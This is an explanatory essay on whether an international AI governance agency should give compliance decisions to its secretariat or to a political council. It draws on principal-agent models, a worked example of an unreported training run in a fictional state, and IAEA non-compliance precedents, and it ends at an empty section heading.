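# Delegating Decisions to an International Secretariat or a Political Council: Who Should Judge in an AI Agency

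## Who decides what in an international agency

An international agency is an organization that states create by treaty to do work that no single government could do alone, or that other governments would not trust it to do. Most agencies have a plenary, a council and a secretariat. All member states meet in the plenary, usually once a year, to adopt the budget and settle the broadest policy questions. The council, in which only some members have seats, makes decisions between plenary meetings. The secretariat is the permanent staff, which collects members' reports, sends out inspectors and drafts most of what the council reads. A director-general, whom member states usually appoint for a fixed term, heads the secretariat.

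The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material is not used to make weapons. It has a General Conference of all its members, a 35-state Board of Governors and a secretariat with its own inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that states comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons. It has the same three-part structure, with a Conference of the States Parties, a 41-state Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat.

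The main difference between staff and delegates is whom they answer to. A delegate on the council votes as her government instructs, and may vote to protect an ally or a trade deal even when the evidence of a breach is clear. An inspector works for the organization and is not allowed to take instructions from any government. Unlike the inspector, though, the delegate represents a government that will have to live with the decision, pay for it and perhaps enforce it. An AI agency would have both staff and delegates, and its founders would have to decide which of them judges suspected breaches.

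### Six steps in one decision

A decision about a suspected breach has six steps, and a treaty can put different people in charge of each. People tend to discuss the issue as a choice between a strong secretariat and a weak one, which is too coarse.

1. Setting the rule: fixing what members must do or report, and where the limits lie.
2. Opening an inquiry: deciding that a particular suspicion deserves the agency's official attention.
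3. Establishing facts: finding out what happened. The product is a technical finding, for example that undeclared material was present at a site.
4. Declaring a breach: applying the rule to the facts. The product is a compliance determination, a formal judgment that a state has or has not broken its obligations.
5. Choosing a response: anything from a request for a late report to sanctions.
6. Reviewing the result: checking whether the state has put things right, correcting mistakes and closing the case.

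In practice, these steps overlap. Some facts arrive before anyone has opened an inquiry, and inspectors may go back for more after the council has met. Separating the steps is still useful because broader labels combine them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of what international bodies for AI might do, treated "monitor compliance" as a single function that includes audits, evaluations and the issuing of certificates and licences. An audit establishes facts, while refusing a licence is much closer to declaring a breach, so a government that would happily leave the audit to staff might want a vote on the licence.

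### A scale of delegation

For any one step, states can give the staff more or less discretion, meaning the range of choices the staff may make without asking them. Most arrangements fit one of four levels. At the lowest, staff advise and the council writes the decision as it likes. At the second, staff draft the decision, but it takes effect only if the council votes to approve it. At the third, the staff's decision takes effect unless the council finds the votes to overturn it. At the highest, the staff's decision is final. States can still amend the treaty or pick another director-general, but they cannot undo that particular decision.

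The biggest jump on the scale is between requiring the council to approve a staff decision and letting the decision stand unless the council overturns it. Councils often fail to act because members disagree, don't want to offend the state under suspicion, or can't get the item onto the agenda. Inaction blocks the staff's proposal under the first rule but leaves it standing under the second. Under the second rule, the number of votes needed to overturn matters a great deal. The council keeps firm control over the staff if a simple majority is enough, but the staff's decision is close to final if every member has to agree, including the state that gains from it.

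The powers described so far are legal ones, and actual influence can be greater or smaller. A council of diplomats who cannot read a training log will usually follow the staff who can, even where the staff may only advise. A director-general with the final say may still hesitate to rule against the largest contributor to the budget.

### An unreported training run

Suppose an AI treaty requires each member state to report in advance every training run on its territory that uses more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to train a model. An engineer then tells the agency that a company in Norland, a fictional member state, has trained a large model without anyone reporting it.

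Long before the engineer sends a message, someone has to choose the 10^26 limit, and someone has to decide a few years later whether it still makes sense. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that pace, a limit that only the plenary can change would soon miss the models its drafters meant to cover. The limit would keep up better if staff could lower it unless the council objected, but Norland's companies would then be bound by a number that Norland's parliament never ratified.

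When the message arrives, someone must decide whether to open an inquiry. If staff can decide alone, they can write to Norland that afternoon. If they need approval, the matter goes to the council, where Norland may have a seat and probably has allies, and the company gets some weeks to clean up its logs. But Norland also has reason to worry about inquiries being opened too readily, since they put trade secrets at risk and mark the country as a suspect, and a rival firm can easily plant a false tip.

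Suppose the inquiry opens and inspectors count 50,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and find power records that show heavy use for 60 days. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Training runs slower than that, so the total depends on the utilization rate, the fraction of full speed the chips averaged. If it was above roughly 39 percent, the run exceeded the limit; otherwise Norland had nothing to report. The staff estimate 40 percent, give or take five points, which puts the total between about 0.9 and 1.2 × 10^26. The estimate is both a technical finding and a judgment, and a council with the power to amend it would be voting on how heavily the chips were used.

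Norland replies that the company did two runs of 30 days each, both under the limit. Inspectors can establish from the logs that the later run started from the model the earlier run had produced. Whether Norland broke the rule depends on whether the two runs count as one, which is a question about what the rule means. Whoever declares the breach should decide that question, but staff could settle it without anyone noticing by writing "one run of 60 days" in their finding. A treaty that gives facts to the staff and verdicts to the council has to specify which of them decides such questions.

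Responses to a breach range from demanding an overdue report, through stationing inspectors in the country for a year, to halting chip sales to Norland. The argument for letting states decide is strongest for this choice of response, because a halt in sales costs the exporting country money and the director-general has no authority over its customs officers. Staff might well demand the overdue report on their own authority, but they could hardly expect more than the right to propose a halt in chip sales.

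The last step is reviewing the result, and it matters who may close the case. If closing it takes a council vote, a few hostile governments may be able to keep Norland under suspicion for years, but if keeping it open takes a vote, the case may lapse because everyone is busy. Review also has to catch errors. Suppose the company later provides meter readings that put the utilization rate at 33 percent. The total then falls to about 0.86 × 10^26, and there was never anything to report. Someone who didn't work on the first estimate should check the new evidence.

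With four settings at each of six steps, there are 4,096 possible agencies, most of which nobody would want. Two plausible ones show the problem with calling an agency "strong" or "weak".

| Step | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Staff advise | Staff propose, council approves |
| Opening an inquiry | Staff decide finally | Staff propose, council approves |
| Establishing facts | Staff decide finally | Staff decide unless overturned |
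| Declaring a breach | Staff advise | Staff decide unless overturned |
| Choosing a response | Staff advise | Staff propose, council approves |
| Reviewing the result | Staff advise | Staff decide unless overturned |

Agency B gives its staff more authority than Agency A does at four of the six steps, but its staff can do less when the council is too divided to find a majority for anything. In Agency A, the staff would still open the inquiry and complete their finding. The case would stop there, leaving the agency with an estimate of what Norland's company did but no verdict on it. In Agency B, the inquiry would never open, so the staff could not use their considerable authority over the verdict. If Agency B's council agreed to open the inquiry and deadlocked only afterwards, the staff's verdict would still stand.

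### Calls for an AI agency, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and colleagues proposed an international oversight body for AI modelled on the IAEA. The same year, Ho and colleagues sketched an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance, and named the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization among its precedents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a narrow class of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the field moves fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close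 likeness, because understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also instructive.

These objections apply to different steps. Difficulty of detection makes it harder to establish facts, whoever does it. The field's speed and disagreement about risks mostly make it harder to set rules, and Ho and colleagues themselves expected that standards would lag behind the field. None of the objections settles whether staff or states should declare a breach.

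In May 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company would support a global body under US leadership with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). At the start of July Altman proposed in the *Financial Times* a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the forum would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Because the forum would include both officials and experts, it would need to decide which of them judges whether the rules have been followed.

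The United Nations' AI bodies are so far advisory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, holds that these initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go further, and on 24 November he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks and for a multilateral framework backed by "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

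Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and in early December nobody knew who would take up the request. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members to win the Security Council's recommendation, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In that poll, on 30 November, the front-runner Rebeca Grynspan had 11 votes in favour but two permanent members against her, while Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had seven in favour and eight against, as reported in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Another contender, Ivonne A-Baki, called in September for regulating AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, in an interview in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Hickok and colleagues regard the choice as critical for AI. It may be critical for the tone and energy of the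 UN's work, but the winner will inherit a panel that writes reports and a forum that holds discussions, and no AI inspectorate. The contest also shows one form of power that states have over any secretariat, since they choose its head and can fail to agree on one.

Of these efforts, only China's has produced a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). By 9 November, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, but the organization was still being set up (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*,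 2026).

WAICO's design is simpler than that of the IAEA or the OPCW. Magliveras, who reviewed the agreement article by article, finds only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. All members sit in the Council, so it also serves as the plenary. It decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, at which point two states would make a quorum. WAICO's listed functions include matching supply and demand for AI among members, building their capacity, and coordinating governance rules and technical standards. Coordinating rules falls under setting the rule. The list does not include inspection, so WAICO's staff would have no mandate to find out what happened in Norland's data centre, and its Council would have no finding to vote on.

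## Why states hand decisions to a secretariat, and when it pays

Political scientists mostly study how member states and staff divide authority using principal-agent theory, which they borrowed from economics. A principal grants authority to an agent, who uses it on the principal's behalf. In an international agency, the member states are the principal and the secretariat is the agent.

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) became the standard account of delegation to international organizations. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, which the party granting it, the principal, can take back. Influence alone does not make anyone a principal. The US Congress can impeach a president, but it is the president's principal only where it has delegated a decision of its own, such as the design of environmental rules, and could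 take it back. By the same test, an AI company that lobbies an agency's inspectors is not their principal, though it may well influence the result.

### What states gain and what they risk

The most obvious gain from delegating to a secretariat is expertise. Few governments could work out from power records how heavily a company used its chips, and it makes little sense for 100 foreign ministries each to learn how. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) offers some evidence of how much expertise matters. In its random sample of intergovernmental organizations, staff of existing organizations had helped design 65 percent. Those that states designed alone tended to be forums for discussion, which need little expertise.

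States also gain speed by delegating. After the 1973 oil shock, the staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrialized countries, knew how to manage energy supplies. A minority of members used the unanimity rule to stop the staff from releasing any, and the other members eventually founded the International Energy Agency.

Neutrality matters most when members distrust each other. An American intelligence report on a Chinese laboratory would persuade few people in Beijing, and the reverse is also true. Both governments might believe an inspector who answers to neither of them.

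The last gain, credibility, is harder to secure. Other governments know that a government that promises to obey a limit may later want to excuse itself or an ally. The promise is easier to believe if someone without that temptation will judge the case. Hawkins and colleagues note that states have empowered some organizations to punish member states to strengthen treaty commitments. But states can take back the powers they delegate, so the promise's credibility depends on how reluctant they are to do so.

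States must weigh these gains against agency slack, which is action by the agent that the principal did not want. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into shirking, where staff put in too little effort, and slippage, where they move policy towards their own preferences. Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, give an example of slippage from the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO judges used a case against the United States to give non-state parties a standing in disputes that they had not had before. Even when staff are perfectly loyal, states still have the work of writing the mandate and watching how the staff use it.

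An international body can have broad formal discretion and still have little autonomy. The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but Hawkins and colleagues judge that they had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results.

Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when their preferences diverge, and also when an organization's voting rules do not match the real distribution of power. Once states have delegated, however, disagreement protects the staff, because members who cannot agree on what the staff did wrong cannot agree to correct it. The more votes a correction needs, the stronger this protection is. A divided membership may therefore give its secretariat a narrow mandate and still have trouble controlling how the secretariat uses it.

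### A model of the choice

Whether the gains outweigh the slack depends on how much the staff know and how far their wishes differ from the council's. Economists have a simple model that expresses both as numbers.

Suppose the agency must decide how many days its inspectors will spend in Norland, the fictional state with the unreported training run, and that the right number is between 0 and 100. We write the right number as a fraction θ, so θ = 0.4 means 40 days. The council does not know θ and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, while the staff know it exactly. The council wants the length of the stay, y, to equal θ. The staff want it to equal θ + b, where b is their bias. A bias of 0.1 means that the staff always want a stay ten days longer than the council would choose if it knew θ. The council's loss is the squared error, (y − θ)², so a miss of 20 days causes four times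 the loss of a miss of 10.

Sobel and Crawford (1982) built the framework in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, used this version of it to compare binding and non-binding procedures.

**The council decides alone.** Its best choice is the midpoint, 50 days. The average loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12, or about 0.083. The square root of that is 0.29, so the stay is typically about 29 days too long or too short.

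**The staff decide freely.** They always choose θ + b, so the loss is b², or 0.010 at b = 0.1 and 0.090 at b = 0.3. The council does better with free staff than with its own blind guess if b is below about 0.29.

**The staff decide up to a cap.** Let the staff choose any length up to 1 − b. While θ is below 1 − 2b, the length they want fits under the cap and the loss is b², as before. This range has width 1 − 2b, so it contributes b²(1 − 2b) to the average. When θ is higher, the staff want more than the cap allows and settle for the cap itself. The error then runs from b too long to b too short, and its square adds up to (2/3)b³ over the range. Altogether:

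loss = b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

At b = 0.1 the cap is 90 days and the loss is 0.0087. At b = 0.3 the cap is 70 days and the loss is 0.054.

The cap is 1 − b because staff who choose the maximum reveal only that θ lies between 1 − 2b and 1. The midpoint of that range is 1 − b, which is the length the council would have picked on the same information. If the council tried to do better by cutting a few days from the staff's choice in milder cases, the staff would anticipate this and overstate θ. Goltsman and colleagues considered rules that deter exaggeration by making the outcome partly random, and proved that the randomness harms the council more than the deterrence helps it. When b reaches 0.5, the cap has fallen to 50 days and the staff's knowledge is of no use to the council.

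**The council decides on the staff's advice.** Staff who want longer stays have a reason to exaggerate, and the council knows it. Crawford and Sobel proved that the staff can then credibly reveal only which of several intervals θ lies in. At b = 0.1 there are at most two intervals, below 0.3 and above 0.3, and the council responds with their midpoints, 15 days and 65 days. The boundary is 0.3 because staff who see θ = 0.3 want 40 days, which is 25 days from either answer, so they gain nothing by misreporting. The loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. At b = 0.3 no such boundary exists, so the council learns nothing from the advice and chooses 50 days, as it would without any.

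| Arrangement | Loss at b = 0.1 (typical miss) | Loss at b = 0.3 (typical miss) |
|---|---|---|
| Council decides alone | 0.083 (29 days) | 0.083 (29 days) |
| Council decides on staff advice | 0.031 (18 days) | 0.083 (29 days) |
| Staff decide freely | 0.010 (10 days) | 0.090 (30 days) |
| Staff decide up to a cap | 0.0087 (9 days) | 0.054 (23 days) |

When the staff's bias is small, most of the benefit comes from delegating at all, and the cap adds little. When the bias is large, staff without a cap do slightly worse than an uninformed council, but staff with a cap do much better than either. Arguments over whether to "trust the experts" tend to leave out this option of a bounded mandate. If the staff instead want stays that are too short, the same numbers hold with a floor in place of the cap.

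Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* posed the problem this way, as a question of which actions to permit. The comparison with advice comes mainly from Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), which found that a principal should hand over the decision, rather than keep it and ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

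The result on vetoes arises because a veto changes what the staff propose, so it is not the harmless safeguard it appears to be. Letting the council revise the staff's decision has a similar effect. When staff with a bias of 0.1 choose 60 days, the council can infer that 50 would have been right and will be tempted to cut the stay. If it does, the staff will ask for more next time, and their decision becomes only advice. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no non-binding procedure can bring the loss below b(1 − b)/3, where b is the bias, even with a neutral mediator or several rounds of talks. At b = 0.1 that floor is 0.030, more than three times the loss under a binding cap, so the council gets most of the benefit of delegating only if it leaves the decision alone afterwards.

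The model describes choices along a scale, such as the length of a stay, the number of sites to visit or the level of a compute threshold. A compliance determination is closer to yes or no, and delegating it may have no advantage over asking for advice. A council with no information of its own does best to follow the staff's recommendation, even if it is moderately biased, so the verdicts are the same as if the staff decided. This holds only if the council votes on the evidence. Members who vote to protect allies will ignore good advice, and the reason to delegate the verdict is then their bias rather than their lack of information.

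### When the assumptions fail

In the model, the council knows the staff's bias exactly, but a cap still works fairly well if the council has only a rough idea of it. If the council considers biases of 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely, the best single cap is about 78 days, and the average loss is 0.033, well under half the loss from a blind guess. Setting the cap too high does no great harm either. A 90-day cap, which is best for a bias of 0.1, gives a loss of 0.063 if the bias is actually 0.3.

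The council faces a harder problem if it does not know which way the staff lean, or if their lean depends on facts that only they can see. For example, inspectors might agree with the council about most sites but disagree sharply about a few politically delicate ones. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that advice may then carry more information, and that Dessein's case for delegating can become stronger or weaker.

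Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested such a situation in the laboratory. A "manager" had to pick one of three projects, but only a "worker" knew which of four states of the world applied. In three states, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's best project reversed those payoffs, and a compromise gave each of them 80. The manager could ask for a message, hand over the choice, or hand it over with some projects ruled out. In theory, a manager who delegates should give full freedom if the chance of agreement is above 70 percent, and should rule out the project the worker prefers in the conflict state if the chance is between about 52 and 70 percent.

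The managers who delegated imposed tighter limits as conflict became more likely. But many kept the decision and relied on messages, and whether managers delegated showed no clear relationship with how well interests matched. Keeping the decision was more reasonable than it sounds, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted. Students playing for points are very different from diplomats, but the 0.031 in the table probably understates the value of advice from a secretariat that agrees with its council most of the time.

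The model also assumes that the staff know θ without having to investigate. Real inspectors have to travel, read logs and do work that makes them unpopular, and they may not make the effort if they expect the council to overrule them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds its theory around this problem. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who knows little will approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

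In their model, the principal learns enough to form her own view with probability E and otherwise follows the agent's recommendation. The agent's work therefore affects the outcome only in the remaining 1 − E of cases. If the council forms its own view half the time, the staff have half the incentive to investigate that they would have if it never did. Giving the staff formal authority encourages them to investigate because the council can no longer overrule them, but it also reduces the council's control.

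Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that increase subordinates' real authority even when the principal keeps every formal power. These include overload, urgency, having several superiors, and a rule that superiors must all agree before they intervene. A council of part-time delegates with a crowded agenda meets several of these conditions.

A good mandate can also look different when the agent must put in effort to learn the facts. Ball and Gao (2024) studied a principal who wants a biased agent to gather information, and found that the best mandate sometimes rules out middle options as well as setting a cap. An agent who has learned nothing would prefer a safe, average choice, so removing that choice gives the agent more reason to investigate. For the inspectors in Norland, this might mean allowing either a short visit or a long one, but nothing around 50 days. A treaty conference seems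 unlikely to agree to that, but a rule that staff must either close a case or justify a full inspection comes close.

The founding of UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on AIDS, shows how much control states will give up to get effort from staff. In the early 1990s the WHO and five other international bureaucracies each ran their own AIDS programme, and the WHO alone raised $37 million for its programme in a single year. Donor governments lost patience and declared in 1993 that one new organization must take over. The six bureaucracies openly condemned the plan, yet the donors gave them the job of designing the new organization. This makes no sense under the simple model, in which more bias should mean a tighter cap. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* explains the decision as an incentive. The donors needed the six staffs' expertise, and freedom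 over the design gave those staffs a reason to put in the work. The staffs used that freedom to secure permanent seats for their own organizations on the new programme's board. It is less clear whether the donors benefited overall, because nobody knows what they would have designed alone.

Finally, in the model, all council members want the same thing. If they differ, 50 days and "θ exactly" are only what the middle member wants. Suppose the staff have a bias of 0.1 and no cap. A government that wants stays 20 days shorter than the middle member does will find the staff's choice 30 days too long every time. It still does slightly better than under a fixed 50-day stay, which would typically miss its wishes by 35 days. Only governments that want stays at least 37 days shorter than the middle member does would prefer the fixed stay. With a bias of 0.3, about half the council would prefer the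 fixed stay, including every government that wants shorter stays than the middle member does.

Members also disagree about what counts as slack. If the staff stay ten days longer than the council's middle members would like, Norland's friends think the inspectors are out of control, while its rivals may complain that the inspectors left too early.

### Where a secretariat's preferences come from

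Principal-agent theorists take the bias as given, and many assume that staff want bigger budgets and more power. Constructivist scholars, who study how norms and identities shape what people want, ask where those preferences come from. In the best-known constructivist account (1999, 2004), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue that a secretariat has authority beyond what states lend it, because people defer to general rules, expert knowledge and an appearance of impartiality. Staff use that authority to classify, for instance by deciding who counts as a refugee. Deciding whether Norland's two 30-day runs count as one would use the same kind of power.

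Barnett and Finnemore trace the failures of international bureaucracies, which they call pathologies, to the same source. Staff can come to treat following the rules as the goal, let small exceptions become normal practice, or apply a standard template to a country it does not fit. Staff need not be selfish to fail in these ways. In the model, such staff have a bias of zero but are wrong about θ, so a cap will catch only some of their mistakes. Review by people outside the secretariat is a better remedy, since colleagues with the same training are likely to make the same mistake.

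Cortell and Peterson combine this account with principal-agent theory. They argue that staff preferences come from professional training and the organization's mandate, but that knowing states fund the organization pulls staff back towards what states want. WHO doctors may see themselves as trustees of the world's health as well as employees of its governments. Officials on loan from national governments are less likely to develop a shared outlook. If this is right, states influence a secretariat's bias when they decide whom to hire. An AI secretariat full of safety researchers would probably favour long inspections, and one full of former AI company engineers might favour short ones.

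*Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* (Jankauskas, 2021) questions whether there is always much bias. Drawing on documents and interviews with delegates and staff, Jankauskas describes a relationship called stewardship, in which the goals of states and staff largely coincide. States trust the staff and supervise them lightly and informally, and the staff look for solutions that suit the whole membership. Jankauskas finds this pattern at the World Food Programme, but finds the conventional pattern of conflicting goals at the Food and Agriculture Organization, another UN body based in Rome. States can therefore use similar formal controls very differently.

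Jankauskas does not claim that all secretariats are stewards, and the World Food Programme is a favourable case because it delivers food, which few governments oppose. An agency that may have to accuse its own members will find it harder to keep everyone's trust, because its staff will give members reasons to withdraw that trust when they do their job and accuse them.

A council doesn't need to know in advance whether its staff will be stewards. In the model, a 90-day cap on staff with no bias raises the council's loss by only 0.0003. If the staff have a bias of 0.3, the same cap cuts the loss from 0.090 to 0.063. The calculation leaves out resentment, however. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite experiments by Falk and Kosfeld on people who dislike being restricted and are willing to punish whoever restricts them. Staff will probably accept a limit more easily if it is in the treaty before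 anyone is hired than if the council imposes it after a quarrel.

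## How the IAEA turns inspectors' reports into findings of non-compliance

By 2015 the IAEA's staff had reported eight states to its Board of Governors for breaking their safeguards agreements, the treaties that let inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In *Proliferation Alert!*, Findlay (2015) reviewed all eight cases and judged that the IAEA had more experience of non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined.

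Article XII.C of the agency's founding treaty, the Statute of 1957, sets out the procedure. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the director-general, who must pass their report straight to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and must also report the matter to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. On this reading, the inspectors establish the facts, the Board declares the breach, and nobody may withhold a case. But the article also makes the inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", so a lawyer could argue that the inspectors decide whether a state has complied.

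A state under inspection has also signed a safeguards agreement, which is worded more loosely than the Statute. Under paragraph 18 of the standard comprehensive agreement, the Board may demand "essential and urgent" action from a state, such as opening a site, without first finding a breach. Under paragraph 19, the Board may report the state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. Neither paragraph contains the word "non-compliance", and both use "may" where the Statute uses "shall". The Board must also give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

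Paragraph 19 also lowers the standard of proof. The staff's estimate of Norland's unreported training run ranged from below the limit to above it. A council applying Article XII.C would have to find that the run exceeded the limit, while under a rule like paragraph 19 it would only have to find that the staff could not rule out a breach. A state would therefore gain nothing by withholding its logs. But an honest state with poor records could also face an adverse finding, and its main protection would be the chance to reassure the council.

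Lawyers disagree about whether the IAEA Statute or a state's safeguards agreement governs findings of non-compliance. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal adviser, argues for the agreement, because some states with agreements are not members of the agency and never accepted the Statute. Others reply that the Statute binds the Board and the staff whatever a state has signed, and that paragraph 19 of the agreement cites Article XII.C of the Statute. The safeguards specialist John Carlson would apply the Statute to unambiguous breaches and use paragraph 19 for inconclusive investigations as well. If the Statute governs, a finding leads straight to the Security Council, so Board members who fear that outcome have a reason to avoid making the finding.

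### What the staff settle before the Board hears of it

In practice a case passes through several people whom Article XII.C does not mention. An inspector briefs a section head, who reports to a division director and to the deputy director-general for safeguards. The deputy decides whether the case is credible enough to take to the director-general. The deputy also sends the director-general a monthly list of smaller irregularities, most of them caused by things like broken equipment.

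These decisions can be close. In North Korea, inspectors found a 60-gram difference between the nuclear material the government had reported and what was there. The staff did not normally count anything under 100 grams as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, then an inspector, wanted the director-general to know anyway, because the North Koreans had been evasive and he suspected that they had more. After considerable debate, his colleagues agreed. North Korea did turn out to have a weapons programme, and applying the threshold strictly would have helped to hide it.

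Staff resolve many small breaches without the Board, although Article XII.C makes no exception for small ones. An inspector who finds a gap in the accounts first asks the plant operator or a local official to explain it. If the explanation does not account for the gap, the safeguards department writes to the government. The department sometimes calls extra access a "visit" to attract less attention. The director-general can then call in the ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital. This approach avoids embarrassing a government over an honest mistake, or the agency if its inspectors were wrong.

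On paper, opening a case is automatic, but the director-general can also use the threat of a report to bargain. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in a sample from Inshas, an Egyptian research site. After an IAEA official mentioned the finding in a speech, Egypt's ambassador sent a letter accusing the agency of incompetence or "ill intention". Mohamed ElBaradei, the director-general from 1997 to 2009, told the ambassador that unless he withdrew it, the Board would receive a detailed account of Egypt's own incompetence. A conciliatory letter arrived within days. The staff still didn't know where the particles had come from, but the Board got no special report on them, only a passage in the annual safeguards report for 2008.

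The staff have this much discretion partly because member states have never agreed on what non-compliance means. The secretariat's glossary has no legal force, and its definition, a "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement", is circular. In 2004 Australia proposed counting only breaches with possible implications for international peace and security. Findlay objects that the Security Council decides what threatens peace, and that the size of a breach is a poor guide. North Korea and South Korea both had small undeclared quantities of nuclear material, but only North Korea's pointed to a weapons programme. Carlson drew up a list of questions, such as whether the breaches form a "systematic pattern", but an accused state could dispute nearly every term in it. Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, would rather let the meaning develop through precedents, as in case law.

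### Eight cases compared

The precedents are hard to reconcile. The table follows Findlay's comparison, with the year in which the Board reached its conclusion.

| Case | Director-general's term | Board's term | Reported to the Security Council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Non-compliance | Non-compliance | Council was already acting |
| Romania, 1992 | Non-compliance (orally) | Non-compliance | Yes, for information only |
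| North Korea, 1993 | Non-compliance | Non-compliance | Yes |
| Libya, 2004 | Breach | Non-compliance | Yes, for information only |
| South Korea, 2004 | Failures to report; serious concern | Same as director-general | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Repeated failures; matter of concern | Same as director-general | No |
| Iran, 2005 | Breach | Non-compliance | Yes, in 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | None | Non-compliance | Yes |

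In the cases of Libya, Iran and Syria, the Board formally found non-compliance although the director-general had avoided the word. Libya was the easy case. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programmes in December 2003, and the Board's resolution the following March declared non-compliance but praised Libya's cooperation. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only", a category that appears in no legal text. The Council welcomed Libya's decision and took no action against the country.

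The Board had much less evidence against Syria. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and the Syrians razed what was left and refused inspectors a second visit. In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, reported that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board relied on that assessment to find Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of its 35 members voted for the finding. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, would have demanded a special inspection first, because a refusal would have made the case stronger. The Security Council had still not acted four years later.

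The Board treated South Korea and Egypt more leniently. South Korean scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000 and experimented with separating plutonium in the early 1980s, all without telling the IAEA. Egypt had failed to declare imported uranium and a series of irradiation experiments. In both cases the Board adopted no resolution, and its chair summed up the discussion and endorsed the director-general's milder wording.

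The difference may lie in intent. Jenkins notes that the states the Board reported had all given inspectors grounds to suspect concealment and an interest in weapons. Pierre Goldschmidt, who was head of safeguards when the South Korean and Egyptian cases arose, accepts in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that neither state showed military involvement or a systematic effort to evade inspection. But he insists that both were in non-compliance and that politics helped to spare them. South Korea was taking part in talks about North Korea's weapons, so reporting it would have been awkward. The US ambassador argued that South Korea's breach was not worth reporting, while Washington was pressing for Iran's case to go to the Council automatically. Both explanations fit the record, and eight cases are too few to distinguish between them.

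The IAEA has no set procedure for clearing a state. In the Romanian and South Korean cases, the Board simply accepted the staff's conclusion that the state had corrected the problems. The United States feared that ElBaradei might clear Iran on his own initiative, so in September 2008 it arranged a Board resolution on Libya to set a precedent that the Board makes such decisions. Even then, the Board relied on his conclusion that Libya's issues were "no longer outstanding".

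### Iran from 2002 to 2006

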